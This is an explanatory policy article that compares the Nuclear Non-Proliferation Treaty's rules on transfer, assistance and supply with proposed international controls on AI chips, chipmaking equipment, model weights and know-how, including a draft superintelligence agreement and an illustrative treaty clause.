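# Non-proliferation rules for AI: can the nuclear precedent stop the transfer of AI models, chipmaking know-how and chip design technology?

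## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbid, and whom does it bind?

Non-proliferation rules aim to stop a dangerous technology from spreading beyond the states that already have it. Under most of these rules, a state that has the technology promises not to hand it over, or to do so only on certain conditions. The best-known example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which dates from 1968 and came into force in 1970. Several proposals would apply a similar rule to advanced AI. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a pact, led by the US and China, that would put export controls on AI chips and on what factories need to make them.

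The NPT divides the world into two classes of state. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet that test. Every other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that India, Pakistan and Israel therefore cannot join as nuclear-weapon states.

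### Article I, clause by clause

The United States and the Soviet Union each had a policy of keeping their nuclear weapons to themselves well before they wrote it into a treaty. That policy was weakening by the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union had promised to help China acquire the bomb, according to *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025). Article I made the policy a legal duty, and it binds only the nuclear-weapon states.

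Article I of the treaty contains two separate promises, one of which concerns transfer. According to the *Text of the Treaty* published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a nuclear-weapon state may not transfer nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices or control over them "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. The recipient could be an ally, a company, an armed group, a state outside the treaty or another of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises. The clause has no exception for transfers that are well intentioned or subject to inspection.

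A nuclear-weapon state also promises not "in any way" to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or otherwise acquire such devices. This clause covers a very wide range of acts, since a blueprint, a training course or a loan could all qualify, but it covers fewer recipients than the transfer clause. It does not stop one of the five nuclear-weapon states from helping another to build warheads. But a state that stays outside the treaty and first tests a bomb after 1967 is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition, so the ban on helping it remains.

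Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states that join the treaty may not receive nuclear weapons or control over them, make or acquire them, or seek or accept help in making them. Read literally, neither Article I nor Article II forbids a country without nuclear weapons from helping someone else's weapons programme. A state with an advanced nuclear industry but no bomb could do a good deal of damage that way, so other parts of the non-proliferation system have to cover such help.

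After more than half a century of practice, the meaning of "transfer" and "control" in the treaty is still disputed. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey and trains those countries' forces to use them. Russia has had a similar arrangement with Belarus since 2023. Critics hold that putting a weapon on another state's territory already transfers it, while NATO governments answer that a transfer takes place only when control passes as well. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the negotiating record and later practice. It finds that these establish only that the treaty still applies in wartime, so handing over control during a conflict would breach it. Hood concludes that the treaty is too ambiguous to settle the disputes over stationing, training and joint planning.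 This should concern anyone drafting a new non-transfer rule, because the ambiguity persists even though a nuclear weapon is a solid object whose owner knows where it is.

The word "assist" in Article I is also hard to interpret. Teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) include a reading labelled permissive, under which a supplier must not refuse knowledge, materials or equipment until it is clear that the buyer will use them for weapons. The slides also include a more cautious test with three conditions: the activity is non-explosive and declared peaceful by its owner, it has a conceivable civilian use, and international inspectors can examine it.

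Both articles cover "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. When the treaty was negotiated, most states believed that nuclear explosions had civilian uses, such as digging canals. But the technology in a canal-digging charge would be indistinguishable from that in a bomb, NTI explains, and its owner could easily adapt it into one. The drafters therefore banned such devices whatever their declared purpose. In exchange, Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful explosions, at low cost and under international observation, without giving them the devices. The idea was abandoned when it became clear how much it would cost to clean up the radioactive debris. India nevertheless cited Article V to justify its 1974 nuclear test.

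### Article III(2): supply on conditions

Nuclear trade consists almost entirely of uranium, fuel, reactors and processing plants rather than bombs. All of these goods have civilian uses, and some can also produce the core of a weapon. Article III(2) governs this trade and differs from Article I in almost every respect.

| | Article I, transfer | Article I, assistance | Article III(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
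| Binds | The five nuclear-weapon states | The five nuclear-weapon states | Every party |
| Covers | Nuclear explosive devices and control over them | Any help, encouragement or inducement to make or acquire them | Nuclear material, and equipment or material specially made for processing, using or producing the weapon-usable kind |
| Recipient | Anyone | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | Any non-nuclear-weapon state, for peaceful purposes |
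| Exception | None | None | Supply is lawful if the nuclear material comes under safeguards |

Safeguards are the declarations, inspections and measurements that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article III(1) already requires non-nuclear-weapon parties to accept them on all their nuclear material. The supply condition therefore matters most for sales to countries that never joined the treaty and may have made no other promise.

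The condition applies to the material rather than the machine, so a seller may export a reactor if inspectors can check the uranium that goes in and the plutonium that comes out. This works because every nuclear weapon needs at least one of a few substances that people can weigh and sample: plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes that sustain a chain reaction. Inspectors can therefore track the material without having to judge anyone's intentions.

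Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, if they comply with Articles I and II, and commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Suppliers and buyers still dispute how much sharing this requires. Nonproliferation eLearning's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* finds no agreed standard for judging whether a state has complied. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

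### How suppliers turned general words into lists

A customs officer cannot enforce Article III(2) as written. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared" or mention national export controls, as VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2020) notes. Two exporting countries could interpret the phrase differently, and the stricter one would lose the sale to the other.

Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna to fix this, chaired by a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. They wanted a common definition of the equipment, and conditions of sale that kept commercial competition fair. By 1972, according to the Zangger Committee's (2005) own history, they had agreed on two memoranda, one for materials and one for equipment. Neither was legally binding, but each government undertook to apply them through its own export law. Most wrote identical letters to the IAEA,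 which circulated them in September 1974. The memoranda became known as the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards.

The committee then spent decades updating its list as technology changed. In 1978 it added plants for making heavy water. In 1984 it filled in the details of gas centrifuges, which spin uranium to enrich it, to reflect ten years of technical change. The biggest expansion, in 1994, added enrichment by lasers, electromagnetic separation and several other methods. By 2005 the committee had made eight such revisions, all by consensus. With a list, exporters know what needs a licence, but a newly invented method isn't covered until the committee adds it.

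India's 1974 nuclear test, which used material from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, led suppliers to form a second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, the group agreed on guidelines in 1977 and the IAEA published them the next year. Fifteen governments from both sides of the Cold War, including the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states, had sent them to the agency by letter (IAEA 1978). The guidelines already contained common criteria for transfers of technology as well as goods.

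The Nuclear Suppliers Group now keeps two lists. Part 1, the trigger list, covers items made for nuclear use, and Part 2 covers dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers. The group updated both at its meeting in Buenos Aires in July 2023. Its conditions are tougher than those in Article III(2) of the treaty, which requires safeguards only on the nuclear material connected with a sale. Under the group's policy for agreements made after 3 April 1992, suppliers should sell trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. The group made an exemption for India in 2008.

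The guidelines also cover knowledge, and they define it more precisely than the treaty does. The edition in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) defines "technology" as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. It can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, which includes training, skills, working knowledge and consulting. Under the guidelines, governments should scrutinize this technology, and software written for listed items, as closely as the items themselves, as far as their own laws allow. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

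One reason to control information as well as equipment is that specific information about a listed item can be worth more to a proliferator than the item itself, according to a letter summarized in NonPro Archive's *Pages 80-81 from FCO 177-1350* (2023). A buyer with the drawings and manufacturing knowledge for a centrifuge can make thousands. The guidelines on enrichment follow the same reasoning. When suppliers sell equipment for established enrichment methods, they should withhold the design and manufacturing technology as far as practicable, and seek terms that prevent the buyer from copying the plant.

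All this coordination is voluntary. Each member decides on its own licences under its own law, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a "no undercut" policy that reduces the temptation to take business from other members. A member that refuses a sale informs the others so that they can refuse it too. Any change to the guidelines needs unanimous consent.

### How national law reaches advice and training

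Since neither group can license or fine anyone, only domestic law can enforce the rule on knowledge. Britain's licensing office, the Export Control Joint Unit, treats "technology (know-how)" as an export in its own right, alongside equipment and material, in its *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*. The more detailed American version is Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, whose current text dates from the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015).

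Part 810 applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad. It covers unclassified technology and defines assistance in nearly the same words as the suppliers' guidelines, as instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting. An American engineer who advises a foreign fuel plant needs authorization, even if she brings no documents.

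Companies have a general authorization to share most technology with countries on an approved list, so they don't need to ask first, though they must report it. For all other countries, they need a specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy, who decides case by case. Before 2015, the rule instead listed the destinations that needed special permission, so any country left off the list was open by default. The addition of Thailand brought the approved list to 51 destinations, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Enrichment, reprocessing (the chemical recovery of plutonium from spent fuel) and heavy water technology need specific authorization for every destination, including close allies.

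The rule also applies inside the United States. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in an American office can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. Foreign employees at licensed nuclear plants get a general authorization if they pass the plant's access checks, they sign a confidentiality agreement, and their employer reports them.

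Part 810 does not cover publicly available information or the results of fundamental research. Whether research qualifies can depend on the contract behind it, even when the physics is the same. Under the Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016), university research done under a company contract is exempt if the university may publish the results, but it falls under the rule if the company may first remove what it wants to keep as a trade secret.

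### How developers make and run an AI model

An AI model of the kind at issue consists of an enormous set of numbers, called model weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them. An automated process called training sets the weights, which number from hundreds of billions to trillions in modern systems, according to Scher and colleagues.

Training a language model starts from random weights. The program reads a stretch of text, split into small pieces called tokens, and predicts the next token. It then measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later rounds, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on tasks they can score, such as mathematics problems or code.

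The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs of this size need thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, along with the data, the training code and people who know how to keep them from failing.

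Running a trained model (inference) takes far less computation than training it. Each new token requires roughly two operations per weight, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ for the same 70-billion-weight model. Stored at two bytes per weight, that model fills 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file has the product of the whole training run and can use or modify it with a small fraction of the hardware needed to train it. Many companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and charge customers to send questions over the internet and receive answers. Another developer may still transfer some of the model's abilities by training a new model on those answers.

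A government that wanted to restrict supply could control the chips, the training methods and the people who understand them, the weights once they exist, or remote access to a model that stays in the country, although only the chips are physical goods.

### From chip design to finished package

The chips pass through three main stages, often in different companies and countries.

Making a chip starts with design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia describe in code what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that description into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them, then checks it for errors before manufacturing begins. Designers also license ready-made blocks from other firms. The finished design is a data file. At this stage, controls could apply to the software, the licensed blocks, the file or an engineer's advice, none of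 which has to be physically shipped.

Fabrication turns the layout file into a physical chip. Most AI chip designers own no factory and hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs; the leading one is TSMC in Taiwan. The layout is used to make masks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer. Machines project these patterns onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch material away, deposit new material and alter the silicon's electrical properties. The cycle repeats for dozens of layers and takes months. The finest layers on the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines commercially. To run a factory well, a foundry also needs process recipes and tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers build up through practice and contact with other skilled people and that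 no manual fully conveys. An exporting government can therefore count the large, rare machines used at this stage, but not the know-how.

The last manufacturing step is packaging. The factory cuts the wafer into individual chips, and a packaging plant mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, with very dense connections between them. Besides protecting the silicon, packaging keeps AI processors supplied with data, because they waste most of their speed when they have to wait for it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, so governments can license it too, along with the packaging equipment.

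Finished AI chips are expensive and easy to recognize. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, and argue that the supply chain is concentrated enough to make it practical to track new chips as they leave the factory. But once the chips are running in a data centre, a customer in another country can rent them over the internet without any chip crossing a border.

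## What would a non-transfer rule for AI say?

No treaty yet bans the transfer of AI technology as Article I of the NPT bans the transfer of nuclear weapons. Governments restrict sales of AI chips through their own export laws, and the proposals to make such restrictions an international duty come from researchers. These researchers disagree about whether to follow the NPT's model, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to spread them. Some of the proposals would instead stop everyone, including the leading countries, from building dangerous AI at all.

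### Five proposals

The most detailed text is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction. Their draft would require all parties to prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, put every large group of AI chips under monitoring and restrict some research. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, and a technical body would handle daily decisions. The draft's transfer rules cover the chips and machines that an outsider could use to build a superintelligence. It doesn't need a rule against transferring a superintelligence itself, since no party may build one.

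Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes developing the US export controls of October 2022 into a Secure Chips Agreement. The United States introduced the controls mainly to keep the best data-centre chips out of China, and several allies later joined them. Under the proposal, an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would write safeguards for the largest training runs and check whether countries follow them. Members would sell large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A country that failed could comply later and ask again. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China, although he would prefer all the main AI states to belong to one forum.

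Belfield calls his plan an NPT for AI and derives it from Article III of the treaty, but his condition is stricter. Article III(2) lets a supplier sell to a country outside the NPT if the nuclear material connected with the sale comes under safeguards. Belfield's test covers the buyer's whole system of AI regulation, which makes it closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's later policy of selling only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material. The plan would apply to a small part of the chip trade, since Belfield and his co-authors estimate that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip. It also assumes, as he acknowledges, that the most capable AI will continue to need huge numbers of the newest chips. Better algorithms, or ways of training across scattered sites, would weaken the case for it.

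*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes the arrangement closest to the nuclear model, which it calls "NPT+", for non-proliferation plus norms of use. A few leading states would keep the technology and limit its spread, agree among themselves how to use it, and compensate the countries they exclude. Those countries might still get many of the benefits through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on its owner's servers. NPT+ could take the form of a treaty, an informal arrangement among suppliers or one country's export controls. It leaves the great powers mostly free to build what they like, so it requires less intrusive inspection than a cap on development.

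Another proposal is for a coalition of middle powers, countries that can neither win a race to superintelligence nor persuade a superpower to stop. They would act without waiting for the United States or China. Members would impose export controls on AI-relevant hardware and software, and would also restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The NPT governs what members supply but has no comparable rule on what they buy from outsiders. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. With the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, the coalition would control essential parts of the chip supply chain. Without them, its main leverage would be as a customer. It would use its leverage to bring other countries into a verification system such as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

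A 2025 strategy relies mostly on deterrence and gives non-proliferation a supporting role. Under its doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each great power refrains from seeking AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. The strategy's non-proliferation measures are aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. They would consist of export controls on AI chips and better security for model weights, with no new treaty.

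| Proposal | Who is bound | What is controlled | What members may receive | What outsiders are denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: draft agreement | All parties, under a council of the US and China | AI chips, chipmaking equipment, large training runs, some research | AI chips by default; equipment if the council agrees | AI chips and equipment by default; other advanced chips unless authorized |
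| Belfield: Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-producing states and others that join | State-of-the-art AI chips and the very advanced equipment that makes them | Large quantities of the chips, if the agency finds them compliant | Large quantities of the chips, until they comply |
| Coalition of middle powers | Signatories, once they reach 20% of world GDP and population | AI-relevant hardware and software, AI services | Trade with other members | Hardware and software from members; free access to members' markets for AI services |
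| Emery-Xu and colleagues: NPT+ | A small club of leading states; in a treaty version, excluded states too | The underlying AI technology | Club members keep and develop it | The technology itself, though perhaps not API access to it |
| Deterrence strategy | States under their own laws, with no treaty | AI chips and model weights | No special entitlement | Chips and weights, for rogue actors |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers held back from developing a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it. They think the only multilateral approach with a strong record is non-proliferation combined with norms of use. This argument counts against the draft by Scher and colleagues. They do cite a precedent for stopping a new weapon early, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, but the article they quote from it prohibits using and transferring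 such lasers, not developing them, and they concede their own agreement has to go further. They also say their precedents show only that similar provisions are feasible, and that the political will for the full agreement doesn't exist today.

Still, a better record does not make NPT+ the right rule if Scher and colleagues are correct about the danger. They think a superintelligence would threaten everyone no matter who built it, so allowing only a select group to build one would leave the main risk in place. A reader who worries more about a hostile state or a terrorist group obtaining a powerful but controllable system has much less reason to restrain those in the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that AI may have features that make non-proliferation less effective than it was for nuclear weapons, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which kind of regime is most feasible.

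### Membership instead of a cut-off date

Article I contains the central promise of the draft by Scher and colleagues. Each party undertakes not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so, and not to engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward it. The article also says that when some parties take reasonable steps against a project in a state that has not joined (a "non-party"), every other party "assists, or does not impede" them.

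Scher and colleagues explain that they wanted something stronger than the NPT's ban on assisting, encouraging or inducing. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, and the authors think the world could not survive a comparable failure with superintelligence. Their wording is weaker than that explanation suggests, because the "or" allows a party to keep the promise by doing nothing except staying out of the way while others act.

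Under the second paragraph of Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips and manufacturing capabilities that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and "Non-Parties are denied such access". The NPT's 1967 cut-off prevents any country from entering its privileged class by signing, whereas under the AI draft a country gains access to chips by joining and accepting supervision. This removes some of the unfairness of the nuclear treaty, although the United States and China keep powers that no other party has.

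A version of the draft also accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article I of that version has almost the same wording, but refers readers to Article VI for the details of the denial. The paper's version omits that reference, even though Article VI contains the rules on sales.

### Article VI: chips and machines

Under Article VI, the technical body coordinates monitoring of the plants that make AI chips, and of key inputs, so that it can track every new chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Monitoring starts with fabrication of the processor and the high-bandwidth memory and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. If monitoring isn't feasible at a plant, the plant must stop making AI chips until it is. Paragraph 4 bars any party from selling or transferring AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the technical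 body authorizes and tracks the transaction.

Authorization works differently for three kinds of transaction. For AI chips that stay within the membership, officials approve a transfer unless they have a good reason not to, which export licensing calls a presumption of approval, but the seller still has to ask. Under Article V, a party must notify the technical body at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, even between two sites in one country, and wait for its approval. Inspectors may watch the transfer.

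Transfers of chipmaking equipment have no presumption of approval, even between parties. Each one requires consensus on the Executive Council, which assesses the risk that the receiving party will divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Because the rule covers transfers "within or between Parties", read literally it would require China's consent before an American toolmaker could sell an etching machine for AI chips to a factory in Arizona, and American consent for the same sale in China. The NPT gives no state comparable control over another's domestic trade.

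Sales of chips or equipment to non-parties, or to entities outside a party's territory, are subject to a presumption of denial, which is softer than the flat denial in Article I of the same draft. Article VI sets no test for overcoming the presumption, so the technical body could in principle approve an exception unless the United States or China vetoed it.

Scher and colleagues would treat equipment more strictly than chips because a chip factory could supply its owner for many years, whereas AI chips typically last only a few, which limits the damage from a bad sale. Nuclear suppliers likewise guard enrichment technology more closely than reactor fuel. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a country that joins, builds a chip industry with other parties' help and then withdraws. The same concern explains paragraph 7, which lets the council cap the world's annual production of AI chips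 so that no party can stockpile them before leaving.

Article VI also covers advanced chips that are not meant for AI. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre processes, introduced around 2011, or newer ones, so the category includes the processors in ordinary phones. Parties may trade these chips, and the equipment for making them, freely among themselves. Sales to non-parties need authorization from the technical body, but the draft does not specify whether the body should normally grant or refuse it. Phone and computer makers in a country that stayed outside could therefore need permission for their basic components, a much broader restriction than Belfield's.

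The two kinds of equipment will be hard to separate. The draft defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment "used to" fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, and leaves the full list to an annex. But as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, some of the same processes produce both AI chips and smartphone chips. A lithography machine sold to a smartphone-chip factory in a party state would need no approval under paragraph 6. If the factory later used it to make AI chips, it would become the kind of machine whose sale requires consensus on the council. Monitoring the factory might reveal the change, but only after the sale.

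Drafters would also have to settle Taiwan's status early. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors in Taiwan, which few governments recognize as a state that could sign a treaty. If Taiwan counts as an "entity outside a Party State", the presumption of denial would cut the world's leading chip factories off from new equipment. Scher and colleagues propose following nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

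The nuclear precedent for the denial rule is weaker than Scher and colleagues suggest. They list Article III(2) of the NPT among their precedents for an embargo and paraphrase it as an agreement not to provide nuclear material or equipment, but they leave out the condition that allows supply under safeguards. With that condition included, the article supports Belfield's plan, which lets outsiders buy once they accept checks. A presumption against all outsiders looks more like another precedent on their list, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western states restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

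Under Article VI, non-parties could still use AI chips over the internet by renting ones located in party states. The technical body would monitor those chips for forbidden training, as it would for any other user. This is the closest the draft comes to the NPT's bargain of peaceful use under inspection. Scher and colleagues add that parties could also ban non-parties from renting chips, or even from using AI models through APIs.

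### Article VIII: research, but not teaching

Article VI covers only objects. The draft addresses knowledge of how to design and make chips in Article VIII. That article's list of restricted research includes advances in fabricating AI-relevant chips, the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, better methods for training general-purpose AI, and methods for training it outside monitored facilities.

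Scher and colleagues include the hardware research to protect the monitoring system. Inspectors can follow AI chips today because very few companies can make them, and a simpler manufacturing method would change that. More efficient chips would also make a hidden data centre harder to find, because it could do the same work with less electricity. This measure aims to keep everyone's technology from advancing and has little to do with keeping existing technology away from outsiders.

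The article then divides restricted research into "controlled" research, which a party must monitor on its territory, and "prohibited" research, which it must prevent altogether. Paragraph 4 also bars parties from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, or providing controlled tools or chips. Scher and colleagues wrote this long list to cover projects that cross borders. If a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, each government is responsible under paragraph 4 for the part that happens on its own territory.

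This ban resembles the assistance clause of the NPT and is in some ways more precise, but it doesn't cover everything an outsider would want to learn. An engineer from a party state might teach a non-party's factory to run a manufacturing process that has been in commercial use for years. She isn't advancing fabrication, so her teaching doesn't obviously count as restricted research, and the ban on teaching covers only prohibited research. She also isn't selling a chip or a machine, so Article VI doesn't apply.

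A government that wanted to stop her could cite other parts of the draft. One stated aim of the monitoring in Article VI is to ensure that "unmonitored supply chains are not established", and her lessons could help to establish one. Article I denies non-parties "manufacturing capabilities", a phrase broad enough to include skill. It also has a general ban on activities that advance toward superintelligence, but the ban covers them "as described in this Agreement", so its scope depends on the specific articles. The technical body could also revise the definition of restricted research. But no article expressly bars teaching an existing process to a non-party, and a company defending such a contract would have a reasonable case.

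In their advice on what governments could do now, Scher and colleagues recommend international controls to keep tacit knowledge, chips and research from groups of concern, but the treaty text does not make controlling tacit knowledge a duty. They also cite the American "deemed export" rule as a model for containing restricted research inside a country. Under Article IX, the parties could interview people who had worked on restricted topics and monitor their employment, and the commentary suggests extending this to semiconductor engineers if states will pay for it. Another sketch of a superintelligence non-proliferation agreement does include "do-not-assist" rules for people and firms, alongside its export controls.

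The version of *Article VIII* that accompanies the book has the same gap. Its two items on chips are identical to those in the paper, which concern advances and better designs. It calls the worst class of research "banned" instead of "prohibited", and its definition is wider because it restricts research into any form of AI beyond machine learning and any improvement in the efficiency of AI use.

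The draft also has no article that expressly forbids parties from giving non-parties the weights of existing models. Scher and colleagues could leave this out because they consider today's models tolerable and aim to stop the training of more dangerous ones. They also accept that nobody can recall published weights. Under NPT+, by contrast, the weights of the leading models would be among the main things to protect.

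### Article I of the NPT, rewritten for AI

The clause below is an illustration, and no government or organization has proposed it. It adapts the structure of NPT Article I and adds the supply condition from Article III(2), so that one provision covers finished systems, the goods needed to make them, and assistance.

> Each Party undertakes:
>
> (a) not to transfer to any non-Party, directly or indirectly, a covered AI system or control over it;
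>
> (b) not to supply any non-Party with AI chips, or with machines for making them, unless they come under safeguards; and
>
> (c) not in any way to assist, encourage or induce any non-Party to build a covered AI system or to design or make AI chips, including through training, technical data, working knowledge or consulting.

Limb (a), on finished systems, is based on the transfer clause of NPT Article I but covers fewer recipients. The nuclear clause bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", which is workable because nobody has a lawful reason to buy a nuclear weapon. Companies routinely sell AI systems to each other, and the same wording would ban those sales. Limiting the ban to transfers to non-parties avoids this, but a party could still pass a system to another party that later withdraws.

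The phrase "covered AI system" needs a definition that officials can apply. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, but regulators could not wait for proof that a system meets that definition. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits and without authorization is aiming for superintelligence. A transfer rule could likewise presume that a model is covered if its training exceeded a certain number of FLOP, unless its owner showed it to be harmless. That number would need regular revision because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

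"Transfer" and "control" are harder to define. Unlike a state that gives away a bomb, a company that sends someone a copy of a model keeps the original. A customer who uses a model through an API directs its work without holding the weights, while the owner can cut off access at any time. If the customer's use counts as control, limb (a) forbids ordinary AI services to non-parties, including the access that Emery-Xu and colleagues would offer excluded countries as compensation. If it doesn't, a non-party could use a covered system for almost anything its owner failed to block. The NPT's parties still dispute what "control" means after half a century, so the drafters of an AI clause should specify whether it includes API access.

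The precedent for limb (b) is Article III(2), and Belfield's agreement is its AI counterpart. Without everything from "unless" onwards, limb (b) would be close to Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues. They define AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI computations, but add that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. Because they admit that there is no clear boundary, they attach their monitoring duty to the total computing power of a group of chips. A sales rule can't avoid the problem so easily, because a customs officer sees one shipment and doesn't know what the buyer already owns.

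The drafters would have to choose between Scher and colleagues' "used to" and the NPT's "especially designed or prepared" to define which machines the rule covers. Under the NPT's wording, coverage depends on how a machine is built, which an exporter can establish before the sale, but this would miss general-purpose equipment that chip factories also rely on. Nuclear suppliers needed a second, dual-use list for such goods. "Supply" should cover leases, spare parts and repairs as well as sales, or a company could keep an outsider's factory running for years without breaking the rule. The drafters would also need to specify what inspectors check under "safeguards", since nuclear safeguards track nuclear material, which chips don't contain.

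Limb (c) is based on the assistance clause of NPT Article I, and the kinds of help it lists come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's definition of technology. It would cover an engineer who teaches an established process, because it applies whether or not the knowledge is new. It would also bind every party, whereas the NPT clause binds only the five nuclear-weapon states.

The words "assist" and "in any way" would cover much more in AI than in the nuclear field. A university course on semiconductor physics eventually helps a foreign student make chips, and a published paper on training methods helps its readers train models. The nuclear guidelines exempt public information and basic scientific research. An AI clause would need the same exemptions, along with a test for whether a company has published something to avoid the rule. Drafters would also have to decide whether someone who helps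 breaks the rule only if they know what the recipient intends.

The clause binds states, but most people who could help work for companies, so it needs a companion duty like Scher and colleagues' Article VIII, which requires each party to prevent prohibited research by any entity within its jurisdiction. Even that duty might not apply to an engineer who resigns, emigrates and joins a foundry in a non-party state. To cover such engineers, a government would have to regulate its citizens' employment abroad.

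## Can a ban on transfer cover an AI model?

Limb (a) of the illustrative clause forbids parties to transfer a "covered AI system" to outsiders. To apply it, officials would need to know which systems it covers and what counts as a transfer. The NPT does not define "nuclear weapon", but this has caused few problems because a bomb has only one purpose.

### What corresponds to the weapon?

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons transformed warfare but changed few other sectors. By contrast, they expect advanced AI to change much of economic and political life. They think any sufficiently capable system will probably have both military and civilian uses, because almost all modern AI systems use the same algorithms and techniques.

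Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within a few hours they had 40,000 candidates. Some were known poisons such as the nerve agent VX, and the system rated many of the others as far more toxic. Chemists use the same kind of software to screen out harmful drugs, so it can't be identified as a weapon by its type.

A treaty therefore can't list dangerous models by type, as the nuclear suppliers list centrifuges. It could try to sort them by use. A US rule of November 2026 on advanced chips does this for "commercial recommender systems", programs that only rank, filter or suggest products and content. Data centres may provide computing power for such programs without a licence if someone files a report, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. But the exemption applies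 only to a program "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that job, which rules out any general-purpose model. Drafters also can't rely on the names that governments give these systems, because the rule classes recommender systems as "super intelligence" tools, a term that Scher and colleagues reserve for AI able to destroy humanity.

That leaves two workable tests: how much computation went into training the model, and what the model can do.

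### A threshold of training computation

When the United States put model weights under export control in January 2025, it set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with a trillion weights reaches that level after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Computation is also a convenient measure because developers set a computing budget before training begins, so they know in advance whether the rule will apply.

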